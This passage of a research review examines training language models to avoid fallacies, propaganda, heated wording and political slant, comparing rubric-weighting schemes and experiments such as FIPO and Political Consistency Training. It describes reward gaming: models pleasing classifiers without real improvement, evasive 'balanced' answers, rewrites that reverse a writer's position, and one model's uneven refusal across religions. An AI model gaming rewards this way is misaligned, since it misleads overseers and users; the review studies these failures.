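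Suppose "emotional appeal" and "loaded wording" correlate at 0.9, "attack on character" is unrelated to either, and all three labels vary equally. If the third label has a weight of 1, the formula gives each of the overlapping labels a weight of 1 ÷ √1.9, or about 0.73. The blunt sentence's penalty falls from 3 to about 2.45, which reduces the overcounting but doesn't eliminate it. When *r* labels are nearly identical, their combined weight is about √*r*, so five copies of one label count about 2.2 times instead of five. Shen and colleagues also have a language model delete redundant criteria before they calculate the weights, and a developer of a fallacy score would need to do the same.

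Whitening has produced modest gains. When Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o use rubrics to pick the better answer in each of 350 pairs, its accuracy was 70.0% with equal weights and 73.3% with whitened ones, a difference of about a dozen pairs. The quality of the criteria mattered far more. GPT-4o's accuracy was 55.6% with no criteria and 42.9% with criteria that a model had written without seeing any sample answers.

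Yang, Pan and colleagues independently tested whitening on six benchmarks, and it beat equal weights on all of them, by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points. When they trained three small models on the scores, whitening did better on 13 of 15 measures. The rubrics measured general answer quality, so it is unclear how much whitening would help with fallacy labels.

The method has two weaknesses that could matter more there. It can't tell whether labels appear together because they mean the same thing or because careless writers make several kinds of mistake. It also gives more weight to labels that vary less. If two unrelated labels appear on 1% and 25% of texts, the rarer one gets more than four times the weight, so each of its false alarms changes the total score much more.

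Yang, Pan and colleagues' own method asks a language model which criterion in each pair is more important and calculates weights from the answers. It outperformed whitening on all six benchmarks and all 15 training measures, although they tuned its settings for each benchmark. A list of *K* criteria needs *K*(*K* − 1) comparisons for each prompt, or 1,406 for 38 labels, and more if the answers are inconsistent. The comparisons also measure importance, not overlap, so two copies of an important label could both keep a high weight.

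*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that adding up scores from a long list of criteria can work. The researchers turned the document that Anthropic uses to describe Claude's intended behavior into 329 criteria and repeatedly reviewed the list for overlaps. Where opposite faults were possible, such as feedback that is too harsh or too soft, they made each a separate item. They then took 89 criteria relevant to their experiments and fitted the weights so that the total predicted how a model ranked whole answers. With weights fitted this way, two overlapping criteria tend to split the weight given to what they both detect.

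Changing selected weights shifted the trained models' behavior as intended, largely without affecting other behavior. However, the rankings came from the same model the researchers then trained, so the weights reflected that model's preferences. The researchers also had to correct an incentive to agree with users. For each prompt, they picked the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set and trained the model to imitate it, which gives a model less chance to find loopholes than long reinforcement learning does.

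### Grouping related labels

A simpler approach is to group related labels and score each group as a unit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives credit for a group of criteria only if an answer satisfies all of them. A text with both "emotional appeal" and "loaded wording" would then lose no more than a text with just one. But a single false alarm makes a text lose the group's combined weight. If a group has five labels that each misfire independently on 3% of clean passages, about 14% of clean passages lose the group's credit.

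Yang and colleagues use groups of criteria differently. Their method, rubric dropout, ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model can't rely on any one criterion. Near-duplicate criteria make this less effective. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a group raises this to 50%.

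Late in training on science questions, dropping about half of the criteria individually raised the stronger judge's average score for an 8-billion-parameter model from 50.4 to 57.4. Dropping them in blocks worked better than dropping them individually. But duplicate criteria still count several times whenever they are present, so dropout makes overcounting harder to exploit but doesn't eliminate it.

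*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a model from educational testing. The model estimates one underlying quality from the pattern of passes and failures, much as an exam can estimate ability from which questions a student got right. This method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO across four sets of criteria. For it to work, passing any criterion must indicate more of the same quality, which may not be true of a list that penalizes both hedging and unqualified assertion.

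### What each rule costs

The table compares the main options for a fallacy or bias score.

| Rule | Effect on overcounting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One penalty per span | Removes repeated charges within a span | Further faults in the span are free, and the result depends on where spans end |
| One penalty per passage | Removes all repeated charges | All faults after the first are free, and long texts are at a disadvantage |
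| One penalty per group of labels | Removes repeated charges within a group | Someone has to define the groups, and one false alarm can cost a whole group |
| Whitened weights | Reduces repeated charges | Near-copies still count more than once, and rare labels gain weight |
| Weights fitted to rankings | Shares weight between overlapping labels | The weights copy the biases of whoever ranked the answers |
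| One overall judgment | Avoids adding labels | The developer can't see exactly what the score penalizes |

Applying only one penalty per span and exempting disputed spans is probably the easiest improvement, since it needs no new training data, but it can't correct wrong labels.

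## Training experiments that penalized fallacies and heated language

Researchers have trained small language models to avoid fallacies, propaganda techniques and heated wording. The best-trained models scored much better on the detectors, and readers usually preferred their writing. But most of the improvement in the fallacy experiment came from one type of fallacy, and models trained only to sound appropriate often changed what the original writer had said. All of these models are older and far weaker than current ones.

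### Teaching a model to recognize 13 fallacies

Mouchel and colleagues ran the most direct test, on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Mistral, both from 2023. They first made a baseline by training each model to imitate the existing arguments in their dataset, most of them 5 to 20 words long. They then trained this baseline on their 7,872 pairs, each matching one of these arguments with a fallacious one from ChatGPT. For the claim that urbanization is terrible for the planet, the preferred argument was "Urbanization increases pollution". The rejected one was a false dilemma between destroying the planet and holding back economic growth.

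Eight of the 13 fallacy types are fairly specific: faulty generalization (also called hasty generalization), false causality, circular reasoning, appeal to popularity, *ad hominem*, appeal to emotion, false dilemma and equivocation. The other five are broad categories that cover errors of logic, errors of relevance, errors of credibility, "extension" (attacking an exaggerated version of an opponent's position) and intentional misuse of argument. Each type makes up the same share of the training pairs as it does of LOGIC, the collection of mostly quiz examples. Faulty generalization is the most common, at 18%.

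Mouchel and colleagues tried four standard methods of preference training, including PPO and DPO, and then a method of their own, Fallacy-Informed Preference Optimization (FIPO). FIPO builds on one of the standard methods, contrastive preference optimization (CPO). For each pair, CPO tries to lower this loss:

preference loss = −log σ(β × [log P(sound) − log P(fallacious)]) − log P(sound).

P is the probability that the model assigns to an argument, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term falls as the dataset argument becomes more likely relative to the fallacious one, and the second falls as the dataset argument's own probability rises.

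FIPO also attaches a small classifier to the model. The classifier takes the model's internal state at the end of an argument and predicts either one of the 13 types or "not a fallacy". Its loss is

classification loss = −*w*₀ × log P("not a fallacy", given the sound argument) − *w*ₖ × log P(type *k*, given the fallacious argument).

Here *k* is the correct type, *w*ₖ is that type's share of the training data, and *w*₀ is the smallest of those shares. FIPO minimizes the preference loss plus 0.3 times the classification loss. For example, faulty generalization has a weight of 0.18, so an argument with that correct label adds about 0.29 to the classification loss if the classifier gives the label a probability of 0.2, and about 0.02 if the probability is 0.9.

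The added loss directly rewards recognizing fallacies and affects the model's writing only indirectly, because the classifier and the writing depend on the same internal state. It also favors common fallacy types, since they appear more often and each example carries more weight. If the classifier is equally bad at two types, one that is three times as common has nine times the influence.

### Which fallacies became rarer

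GPT-4 then checked 400 new arguments from each model for fallacies. With FIPO, the fallacy rate fell from 34.5% to 17% for Llama-2 and from 32.5% to 19.5% for Mistral. The best standard methods reached 26% for Llama-2 and 27.75% for Mistral, while DPO slightly raised Mistral's rate. Mouchel and colleagues also tested the Llama-2 models on 100 unfamiliar topics from another dataset, Debatepedia. The table gives the percentage of arguments that GPT-4 assigned to each type.

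| Fallacy | Llama-2 baseline | Llama-2 FIPO | Mistral baseline | Mistral FIPO | Llama-2 baseline, unfamiliar topics | Llama-2 FIPO, unfamiliar topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty generalization | 27.5 | 7 | 23 | 9.5 | 17 | 18 |
| False causality | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.25 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Appeal to emotion | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| False dilemma | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Irrelevance | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 12 | 0 |
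| Circular reasoning | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Other types | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Reported total | 34.5 | 17 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 58 | 45 |

(The published figures for Mistral with FIPO add up to 20, not 19.5.)

All of Llama-2's improvement on familiar topics came from fewer faulty generalizations. Their rate fell by 20.5 percentage points, while the combined rate of the other fallacy types rose from 7% to 10%. Appeals to emotion and false dilemmas each rose from 1% to 2.5%.

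This could be displacement, in which a model uses one fallacy less and others more. But the small categories contain only a few arguments, since 1% of 400 is four and 2.5% is ten. Appeals to emotion also rose for Mistral, from five arguments to 12, which makes chance a less likely explanation for that type. Still, among a dozen types, a few would probably rise by chance.

The way GPT-4 reported fallacies may also have created some of the apparent displacement. Its instructions asked for one type per argument, so an argument with both a faulty generalization and an emotional appeal might count only as a generalization. If training removed the generalization, the emotional appeal would be counted for the first time. One way to allow for this is to exclude every argument that GPT-4 labelled a faulty generalization. Among the rest, the share with some other fallacy rose from 9.7% to 10.8% for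 Llama-2 and fell from about 12% to 11% for Mistral. There is little sign here that the models replaced generalizations with other fallacies or learned to avoid the others.

On unfamiliar topics, FIPO did not reduce Llama-2's faulty generalizations. Most of the improvement came from irrelevant arguments, which fell from 12 in 100 to none. Appeals to emotion rose from 7 to 12, and to between 13 and 16 with DPO, PPO and CPO. The fourth standard method, KTO, does not use fallacy types, but it had a total fallacy rate of 44% and left appeals to emotion at 7. CPO without the added loss had a total rate of 63%, which is worse than the baseline. A hundred arguments are too few to rank the methods, but the result does not support the idea that FIPO taught Llama-2 to avoid faulty generalizations in general.

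Two further tests suggest that FIPO worked mainly by concentrating on the most common fallacy. When all fallacy types had equal weight, the fallacy rate was 29%, about the same as the 28% for CPO, which lacks FIPO's added loss. When the training data contained equal numbers of each fallacy, the rate was 37.5%, worse than the baseline, though that dataset was also less than a third of the size. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that training should follow the natural frequency of fallacies. Faulty generalization made up about 80% of what GPT-4 flagged in the baseline's arguments, so a method could lower the overall rate a great deal by reducing that fallacy alone.

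Increasing the weight of the classification loss reduced fallacies further but made the arguments worse. A weight of 0.1 had almost no effect on the fallacy rate, and Mouchel and colleagues chose 0.3 as a compromise between reducing fallacies and maintaining argument quality. A developer who looked only at the fallacy rate would have chosen a higher weight.

It is also unclear how much the training improved on a good prompt. Llama-2 had reached 21% with only a prompt about avoiding fallacies, compared with 17% for FIPO. The figures come from different sets of topics, so the comparison is rough.

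### How far to trust the counts

These results depend on GPT-4's judgement. To check it, Mouchel and colleagues showed crowd workers GPT-4's answers and asked whether they agreed. The majority of three workers agreed 95.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence than if the workers had chosen the same labels unprompted, because it is easier to accept a plausible answer than to arrive at it independently. In an earlier attempt, workers had chosen for themselves among the 13 fallacy types and "not a fallacy", and at least two of three gave the same answer for only 47% of 200 arguments.

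Mouchel and colleagues also labelled 200 arguments themselves. They found irrelevance more often than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 often chose "faulty generalization" where they saw false causality. Some of the large fall in faulty generalization may therefore have been a fall in false causality. This confusion matters less for the total number of fallacies, which includes both types.

GPT-4 never reported four of the fallacy types in the trained models' arguments: errors of logic, extension, credibility and intentional misuse. The training data penalized all four, but the test could not show whether the penalty had any effect. Some of these faults may have been absent, since a 20-word argument has little room to exaggerate an opponent's position, but GPT-4 may also have missed them or labeled them as other types. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) raises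 a related doubt about the tests researchers use to choose detectors.

A more serious problem is that every sound argument in the training pairs came from the dataset and every fallacious one came from ChatGPT. The model could reduce its loss by learning to tell the two sources apart, without learning anything about reasoning. Mouchel and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the same texts to supply rewards for PPO, and they took its accuracy of over 95% as a reason to trust it. But detectors have done much worse on most other collections of fallacies, so the high accuracy may mean that ChatGPT's fallacies were easy to spot by their style. One of them begins "I know someone who smoked cannabis and became successful" and concludes that everyone who smokes it will succeed. A model could learn to avoid that phrasing and still make the same kind of hasty generalization with different wording.

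Nobody has shown that FIPO learned this shortcut. GPT-4 judged without the training labels and still found half as many fallacies. A fairer experiment would have ChatGPT write both arguments in each pair, so that the writer's identity would not distinguish them.

Mouchel and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed the dataset's arguments were sound. The baseline model had learned to imitate those arguments, and GPT-4 flagged about a third of its output as fallacious. If GPT-4 would also flag many of the originals, then many of the arguments used as good examples in training were fallacious by the study's own measure.

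Training halved the fallacy rate, and human readers did not find the arguments worse. Crowd workers compared 200 arguments from each trained Llama-2 model with the baseline's arguments on the same topics. FIPO's arguments won 46% of the comparisons and lost 23%, while CPO's won 50.3% and lost 40.3%. The rest were ties. Adding the classification loss, which distinguishes FIPO from CPO, therefore mainly turned losses into ties. Excluding ties, FIPO won about 67% of the time and CPO about 56%. Workers were told to choose the argument that addressed the topic and stance most clearly, so the comparison measures clarity more than sound reasoning.

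### Removing propaganda techniques

In a newer experiment, *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) avoided the problem with the source of the training texts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model to write neutral articles even when a user asks for propaganda. They started from 1,000 news articles, about half of them propaganda. Llama wrote a neutral version of each propaganda article and a propaganda version of each neutral one. The preferred and rejected texts therefore both included human and machine writing, so a model could not succeed just by telling human from machine writing.

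Jose and colleagues then asked the trained models to write propaganda on 250 new subjects. One detector classified each article as propaganda or not, and another counted five techniques: name-calling, loaded language, appeal to fear, flag-waving, and exaggeration or minimization. ORPO, in the table, trains a model on preference pairs while also teaching it to imitate the preferred text.

| Training | Articles flagged as propaganda | Techniques per article |
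|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| Imitation of neutral articles only | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

Two people who did not know the detector's verdicts read 50 of the ORPO articles. One classified 49 as non-propaganda and the other all 50, so readers could see the improvement too. Imitation worked nearly as well as ORPO without using any rejected texts, so a developer may be able to get much of the benefit from good examples alone.

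Training was also harder for a user to override than an instruction. When Jose and colleagues told GPT-4o in its system instructions not to produce propaganda and then asked it to write some, the detector flagged 99% of the outputs. Prompting worked better for Mouchel and colleagues, but no request in their test contradicted the prompt.

The technique detector made mistakes that would matter in a reward. It flagged "languishing" in a report on sugar prices as loaded language, "praying for our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving, and an insult that an article only reported. Jose and colleagues did not use this detector as a reward, so the models had little opportunity to exploit its mistakes. The propaganda detector had more influence because it sorted the original news articles into propaganda and non-propaganda before training and then measured the result.

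The experiment does not show whether the trained model's articles were accurate or informative. The propaganda prompt included an instruction to select only facts that supported one side, but none of the five labels covers selective use of facts. The two human readers who classified the 50 articles might have noticed one-sidedness, but only if they knew enough about the subject to see what was missing.

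### Rewriting angry arguments

A reward can also target heated language. In *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024) trained an instruction-following version of the original 2023 LLaMA to rewrite posts from online debates. The reward came from a classifier trained on people's judgements of whether posts were appropriate. A post could be inappropriate because its emotions were deceptive or excessive, because the writer wasn't serious or open to other people's arguments, or because its meaning was unclear.

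The reward balances appropriateness against similarity to the original:

reward = α × similarity + (1 − α) × appropriateness − KL penalty.

Similarity is a BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare the meanings of the words in two texts. The KL penalty was weak, with a weight β of about 0.0019. At that weight, the exact solution to the formula would multiply a text's odds by more than 200 for a reward advantage of 0.01. Training rarely reaches that solution, but the penalty would not have stopped the policy from moving far from its starting point.

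Ziegenbein and colleagues trained four versions with different weights and tested them on 225 inappropriate posts. They also paid five people to rewrite the same posts. In the table, classifier success is the share of rewritten posts that the classifier accepted as appropriate. Readers rated appropriateness and preserved meaning from 1 to 5, and the last column gives the average rank among the six versions (1 is best).

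| Version | Classifier success | Similarity | Appropriateness (readers) | Preserved meaning (readers) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.62 | 0.62 | 3.22 | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| Appropriateness only | 0.96 | 0.25 | 3.77 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| More weight on appropriateness | 0.93 | 0.36 | 3.50 | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| Equal weights | 0.83 | 0.47 | 3.15 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| More weight on similarity | 0.37 | 0.81 | 2.70 | 4.75 | 5.15 |
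| Human rewriters | 0.77 | 0.39 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.18 |

The weights moved the model in the intended direction. When appropriateness was the only goal, the classifier accepted nearly every rewrite, and readers also found the rewrites more appropriate, but the rewrites lost much of the original meaning.

The classifier's score sometimes rose when readers noticed no improvement. With equal weights, the success rate measured by classifiers rose by 21 percentage points over the starting model, while readers' ratings of appropriateness fell slightly, from 3.22 to 3.15. The classifiers used in the test were closely related to the one that supplied the reward, so their scores may have been too high.

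The human rewriters show that a text can be made polite with less loss of meaning. Readers rated their versions almost as appropriate as those of the model trained only on appropriateness (3.60 against 3.77) and much better at preserving meaning (3.48 against 2.65). The similarity score placed the human versions below those of the equal-weights model, although readers thought the human versions preserved meaning slightly better. A measure that compares wording closely can give a low score to a rewrite that makes the same point in different words.

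Readers nevertheless ranked the appropriateness-only rewrites first 45% of the time, more often than any other version. This is evidence for the reward, but readers agreed with each other only weakly (a correlation of 0.31). They also rated these rewrites the most fluent, at 4.16 compared with 3.40 for the starting model, so they may partly have been choosing better prose.

### Reversed and missing claims

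Readers' comments on the appropriateness-only rewrites were mostly positive, but some readers objected that a rewrite had reversed or neutralized the writer's position by changing a word such as "not" or by adding counterarguments. Ziegenbein and colleagues describe such cases as rare, though more common in short posts. The classifier's definition may encourage them because it counts a lack of openness to other arguments as a fault, which a model can remove by conceding that the other side has a point.

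One of the randomly chosen examples in the paper's appendix is a post arguing against abortion. It says that a fetus is a living form and that women who become pregnant through rape should give the child up for adoption. The model with more weight on appropriateness wrote the opposite: "Every woman has the right to make this decision for herself." The appropriateness-only model wrote that each person's view deserves respect and that the decision should involve medical professionals. The model with more weight on similarity corrected some of the spelling and kept the argument.

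Another post, in a debate about prosecuting Bush administration officials, calls for "some dumb Texan" and Tony Blair to be tried for war crimes, and says that Hitler invaded Poland in 1932. The appropriateness-only model replaced the demand with remarks about international cooperation and accountability. Most editors would also drop the insult, but the model dropped the accusation too, as the vague sentence in the river example did. The rewrite also implied that German and British leaders had already faced justice, which the original did not say.

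All five versions kept the wrong date for the invasion, which took place in 1939. The appropriateness classifier cannot check dates, and the similarity term rewards leaving them unchanged.

### Small edits that add up

In a follow-up, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this loss of meaning by rewarding small edits. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model with GRPO to suggest separate changes to each sentence. Three classifiers checked whether an edit preserved the meaning, kept the sentence fluent and followed the pattern of additions and deletions typical of human editors. The reward was

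reward = 0.5 × appropriateness after the accepted edits + 0.5 × share of edits accepted.

The table compares this reward with others on the same 225 posts. Its success rates are not directly comparable with those in the 2024 paper because the follow-up processed the texts differently.

| Model | Classifier success | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 before training | 0.40 | 0.71 |
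| Trained on appropriateness only | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Trained on small edits, one round | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Trained on small edits, eleven rounds | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5, prompted without training | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Training a newer model on appropriateness alone, with a different algorithm, produced the same trade-off as in 2024, so the original result is unlikely to be specific to the older model.

The reward for small edits preserved meaning but raised appropriateness only from 0.40 to 0.42, or about four posts. Half of the reward depends only on whether edits pass the checks, so the model can earn that half with harmless changes. One of the edits that human evaluators rated highest changed "I AM an atheist" to "I am an atheist", which is a sensible correction but doesn't make a hostile argument much less hostile.

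Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth fed the model's output back to it for eleven rounds. Appropriateness rose to 0.66 and similarity fell to 0.50. About 85% of the edits in the last round still passed the meaning check. The check compared each edited sentence with its previous version, so nothing limited how far the whole text could drift from the original. They call the result "a generic state of appropriateness" that comes at the expense of the writer's intent. A developer could reduce this drift by comparing each new version with the original.

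In comparisons of 100 posts, readers ranked the eleven-round version first 82% of the time, ahead of the single-round version, the untrained model and the 2024 model with equal weights. As in the earlier experiment, the version readers preferred overall had lost much of the original.

With only a prompt, GPT-5 reached nearly the same appropriateness as the eleven rounds did, and it kept more of the original text. The trade-off may therefore be milder for stronger models, although nobody in these experiments trained a model that strong to raise the appropriateness score.

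### The reader's interest and the writer's

The readers in these studies judged which texts they would rather see. Ziegenbein and colleagues defend using readers' preferences for content moderation because readers are the people abusive posts may harm. They also point out that platforms often delete doubtful posts, so rewriting a post could let its writer take part in a discussion that would otherwise exclude them.

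The writer of the post about abortion would presumably object to a version that defends the other side. Ziegenbein and colleagues acknowledge that changing someone's text without their agreement is ethically doubtful, and that they did not test the writer's view of the changes. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth add that automatic rewriting could become "tone policing" that suppresses passionate or culturally specific ways of speaking and affects marginalized groups most. They recommend that the software only suggest edits for the writer to accept or reject.

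Readers also have an interest in accuracy, which a preference for pleasant text doesn't capture. Someone who reads the rewritten post on a forum will be wrong about what its author believes. If a platform rewrote thousands of posts this way, its users would think people agree with each other more than they do.

A model that answers questions usually has a user's request to fulfill, not an original post to preserve. If a user asks for the best case for prosecuting an official, a calm text about the importance of accountability may satisfy an appropriateness classifier without making the case. The developer can't add a similarity term, because there is no earlier text to compare the answer with. The developer would need a separate check of whether the answer makes the requested argument and includes the evidence for it.

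## Training experiments that rewarded political neutrality

A model can get a high neutrality score by saying almost nothing, so several research groups have also rewarded substance. In the most thorough experiment, Phan and colleagues made a small model more even-handed and more helpful by their measures, and it outscored every leading model they tested. But their reward did not measure factual accuracy.

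### Early experiments

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, trained a classifier to label news articles as coming from liberal or conservative outlets. They then used it to adjust the word choices of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that continues whatever text it receives. The reward was −log P, where P is the larger of the probabilities the classifier assigns to the two sides. The reward is highest, at 0.69, when the classifier rates both sides equally likely (P = 0.5), and falls to 0.11 when P = 0.9. A KL penalty kept the text close to GPT-2's usual writing.

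The main measure of bias fell by 74%, from 1.313 to 0.339. Human readers noticed a much smaller change. On a scale from 1 to 7, 170 crowd workers rated the original text 4.72 for bias and the adjusted text 4.25. They also found the adjusted text better written.

The measure had two weaknesses that may explain the gap. It came from a second classifier trained on the same articles, and the articles' labels recorded only which outlet had published them, so both classifiers could have learned the outlets' house styles. The measure also compared text on one subject with text on all subjects, so a model that leaned equally far left on every subject would have scored zero.

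Madanagopal and Caverlee (2023), in *Reinforced Sequence Training based Subjective Bias Correction*, trained models to rewrite biased sentences. They started from Wikipedia edits like those collected for *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019). They warned that a reward for neutrality alone could teach a model to delete the biased part of a sentence and leave a neutral fragment. To prevent this, they added rewards for fluency and for keeping the original meaning.

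They also trained versions without the added rewards. With the neutrality reward alone, their best model scored 66.51 for neutrality and 82.21 for similarity of meaning. With all three rewards, it scored 66.48 and 94.65. The added rewards preserved more of the meaning with almost no loss of measured neutrality. However, human judges rated the fully trained model slightly worse at preserving content than the same model before reinforcement learning.

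### How Political Consistency Training works

Phan and colleagues call their method Political Consistency Training. It targets covert bias, in which a model takes no open position but treats matching topics differently. For example, when they asked GPT-5.5 to criticize two religions, it wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity but declined to write "a blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms.

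The test for this bias uses 50 pairs of topics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. Five request templates, each used with the words "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong", turn these into 1,000 pairs of requests. One judge reads both answers in a pair and looks for differences in rhetoric, which gives a "sentiment consistency" score. Another judge reads each answer separately and decides how well it does what the user asked, which gives a "helpfulness consistency" score.

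During training, a judge scores each answer separately and never compares two answers in this way. The roughly 1,000 prompts cover topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half of them ask how good or bad a particular position is, such as "Tell me how good stricter gun control laws are for public safety". For these, the judge scores only helpfulness, and a fixed scale converts the score into a reward.

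| Answer | Judge's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent or off topic | 0 | −4 |
| Refuses, or argues the opposite case | 1 | −2 |
| Mostly hedging | 2 | −1 |
| Does the task but gives no specific evidence | 3 | −0.5 |
| Gives specific evidence | 4 | 1 |
| Also keeps a measured tone and deals with strong objections | 5 | 2 |

The requirements for the top score discourage propaganda for whichever side the user names. An answer that uses extreme language, such as calling a policy "catastrophic", can score no higher than 4.

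The other half of the prompts are open-ended, in the form "Tell me about [topic]". For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two texts, called anchors, that mark the ends of a political scale. For the left anchor, it was told to act as a secret left-wing activist who slants the answer while appearing neutral and making no false claims, and it had matching instructions for the right anchor. The judge reads the model's answer alongside both anchors and places it on a scale from 1 (as far left as the left anchor) to 5 (as far right as the right anchor). An answer at 3 earns the most points for balance. The judge also scores the answer's substance from 0 to 2.

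### Two ways to look neutral without answering

Phan and colleagues included the substance score because they expected the model to find two shortcuts. One is short encyclopedic prose that avoids bias by saying almost nothing. The other is a long description of both sides that never reaches a verdict and ends with a remark such as "the debate continues". The instructions tell the judge to give the first a 0 and the second a 0 or 1, depending on how detailed it is. A 2 requires a real conclusion, which can be qualified or recognize merit on both sides.

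The reward multiplies balance by substance, so a balanced but evasive answer loses most of its points. The table compares this reward with one that counted only balance.

| Answer | Balance | Substance | Reward | Reward for balance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Slightly slanted and substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
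| Strongly slanted and substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Without the substance factor, the evasive answer ties with the best one. If the model wrote these four answers to one prompt, GRPO would give the evasive answer an advantage of about +0.96 and make it more likely. With the substance factor, its advantage is about −0.64, so training makes it less likely. A balanced answer in bare encyclopedic prose also gets a reward of zero with this factor, because its substance points are zero.

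The protection against evasion is incomplete, because a balanced evasion still gets a higher reward (4) than a substantive answer with a strong slant (3). If all of the model's substantive answers on a topic are strongly slanted, training would at first push it toward evasion.

Phan and colleagues' method rewards both balance and helpfulness. They say that rewarding balance alone produces hedging and refusals, while rewarding helpfulness alone produces uncritical support for whatever the prompt requests. They report no scores for models trained with only one of the rewards, so the only support for this claim is their description and a figure that plots models by the two measures.

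Their tests of released models show that a model can score high on one of the two qualities and low on the other. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, had the highest sentiment consistency of any released model they tested, at 48.6%, and the lowest helpfulness consistency, at 24.4%. Instructing a newer Claude model to be even-handed raised one score by about as much as it lowered the other. Neither result shows how training on balance alone would affect the model they trained.

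### Results on paired prompts

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. For the main results, they used GPT-5.5 as the judge, then repeated the evaluation with three other judges.

| Evaluation judge | Sentiment consistency before | After | Helpfulness consistency before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 61.5% | 51.6% | 95.1% |
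| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.4% | 56.6% | 45.5% | 95.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.1% | 59.8% | 53.8% | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.6% | 45.2% | 32.2% | 87.1% |

All four judges found large gains. Gemini, which supplied the training reward, gave the trained model a lower sentiment score than GPT-5.5 or Claude did. If the model had mainly learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes, Gemini's score would probably have been the highest. The best released model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6% with GPT-5.5 as judge. The Center for AI Safety, where most of the researchers work, says in its *CAIS Research Roundup* that no frontier model in the test did well on both measures.

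The trained model was still far from consistent. If the percentage is a simple average of the judge's bias scores, which run from 0 to 2 for each pair, GPT-5.5 scored between 38.5% and 77% of pairs as at least somewhat asymmetric.

The model also improved on tests that were less like its training. On Anthropic's paired political requests, the share of pairs treated even-handedly rose from 82% to 98%, and refusals fell from 4% to none. The model volunteered opposing views slightly more often (43%, up from 39%), so it did not become more helpful by leaving them out.

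Another test measured how the model values the lives of different groups by asking it to choose between outcomes for different numbers of people. Its valuations of other racial groups differed from its valuation of white people by an average factor of about 38 before training and about 3 after.

The model's own policy preferences also moved toward the center, although this was not the aim. On a scale where Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is at −11.6 and Donald Trump is at 9.7, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0.

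These results are strong evidence that a reward can reduce measured political asymmetry without making a model evasive. They are weaker evidence about what readers would notice, because all the judges were language models and the study reports no human ratings. The training and evaluation judges also used the same list of 38 techniques, so the model could have learned to avoid those techniques without becoming fairer in other ways.

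### What the midpoint measures

The method defines balance as the midpoint between two anchor texts, one left and one right, so a poorly chosen pair would train the model toward a slanted midpoint. Phan and colleagues acknowledged this and compared four models as writers of the anchors. GPT-5.5 was a poor choice because its left and right anchors were hard to tell apart on 55% of topics, while Gemini's differed strongly on 94%.

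This check shows that the anchors differ and that each leans in the intended direction, but not that they are equally far from the center. Suppose political slant runs from −10 to 10, with the left anchor at −3 and the right anchor at 7. The midpoint is then 2, so training would reward a mild right-wing slant as perfect balance.

Gemini supplied both the anchors and the judgements, and it could have a political lean of its own, like the reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested. The anchors may reduce this problem by giving the judge two fixed points for comparison, whereas a judge that rated answers as "neutral" without them would rely only on its own standard for the center.

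Even perfectly placed anchors only identify the middle of a dispute, and the evidence may support one side. Suppose the river pollution case became a political issue. The left anchor might emphasize the poisoned children and what the owners knew, and the right anchor might emphasize jobs at the plant and doubts about the tests. A substantive answer that plainly reported the company documents could look slightly left-wing and earn 6. One that gave the doubts equal space could earn 12, even if the documents had settled the matter.

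The judge's list of faults includes false balance, which might prevent this. Phan and colleagues also argue that the method changes only positions contested between left and right, not consensus positions, but they did not test this on questions with a well-established answer. When discussing policy preferences, they accept that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus, and they suggest that developers might instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates before recommending policy.

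A midpoint may still be a useful approximation of neutrality. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* cites the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and argues that developers can approximate it even though complete neutrality is impossible. By that standard, moving a model from an obvious slant toward the middle is progress on questions of value, though it is harder to defend on questions of fact.

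### Evidence that nobody checks

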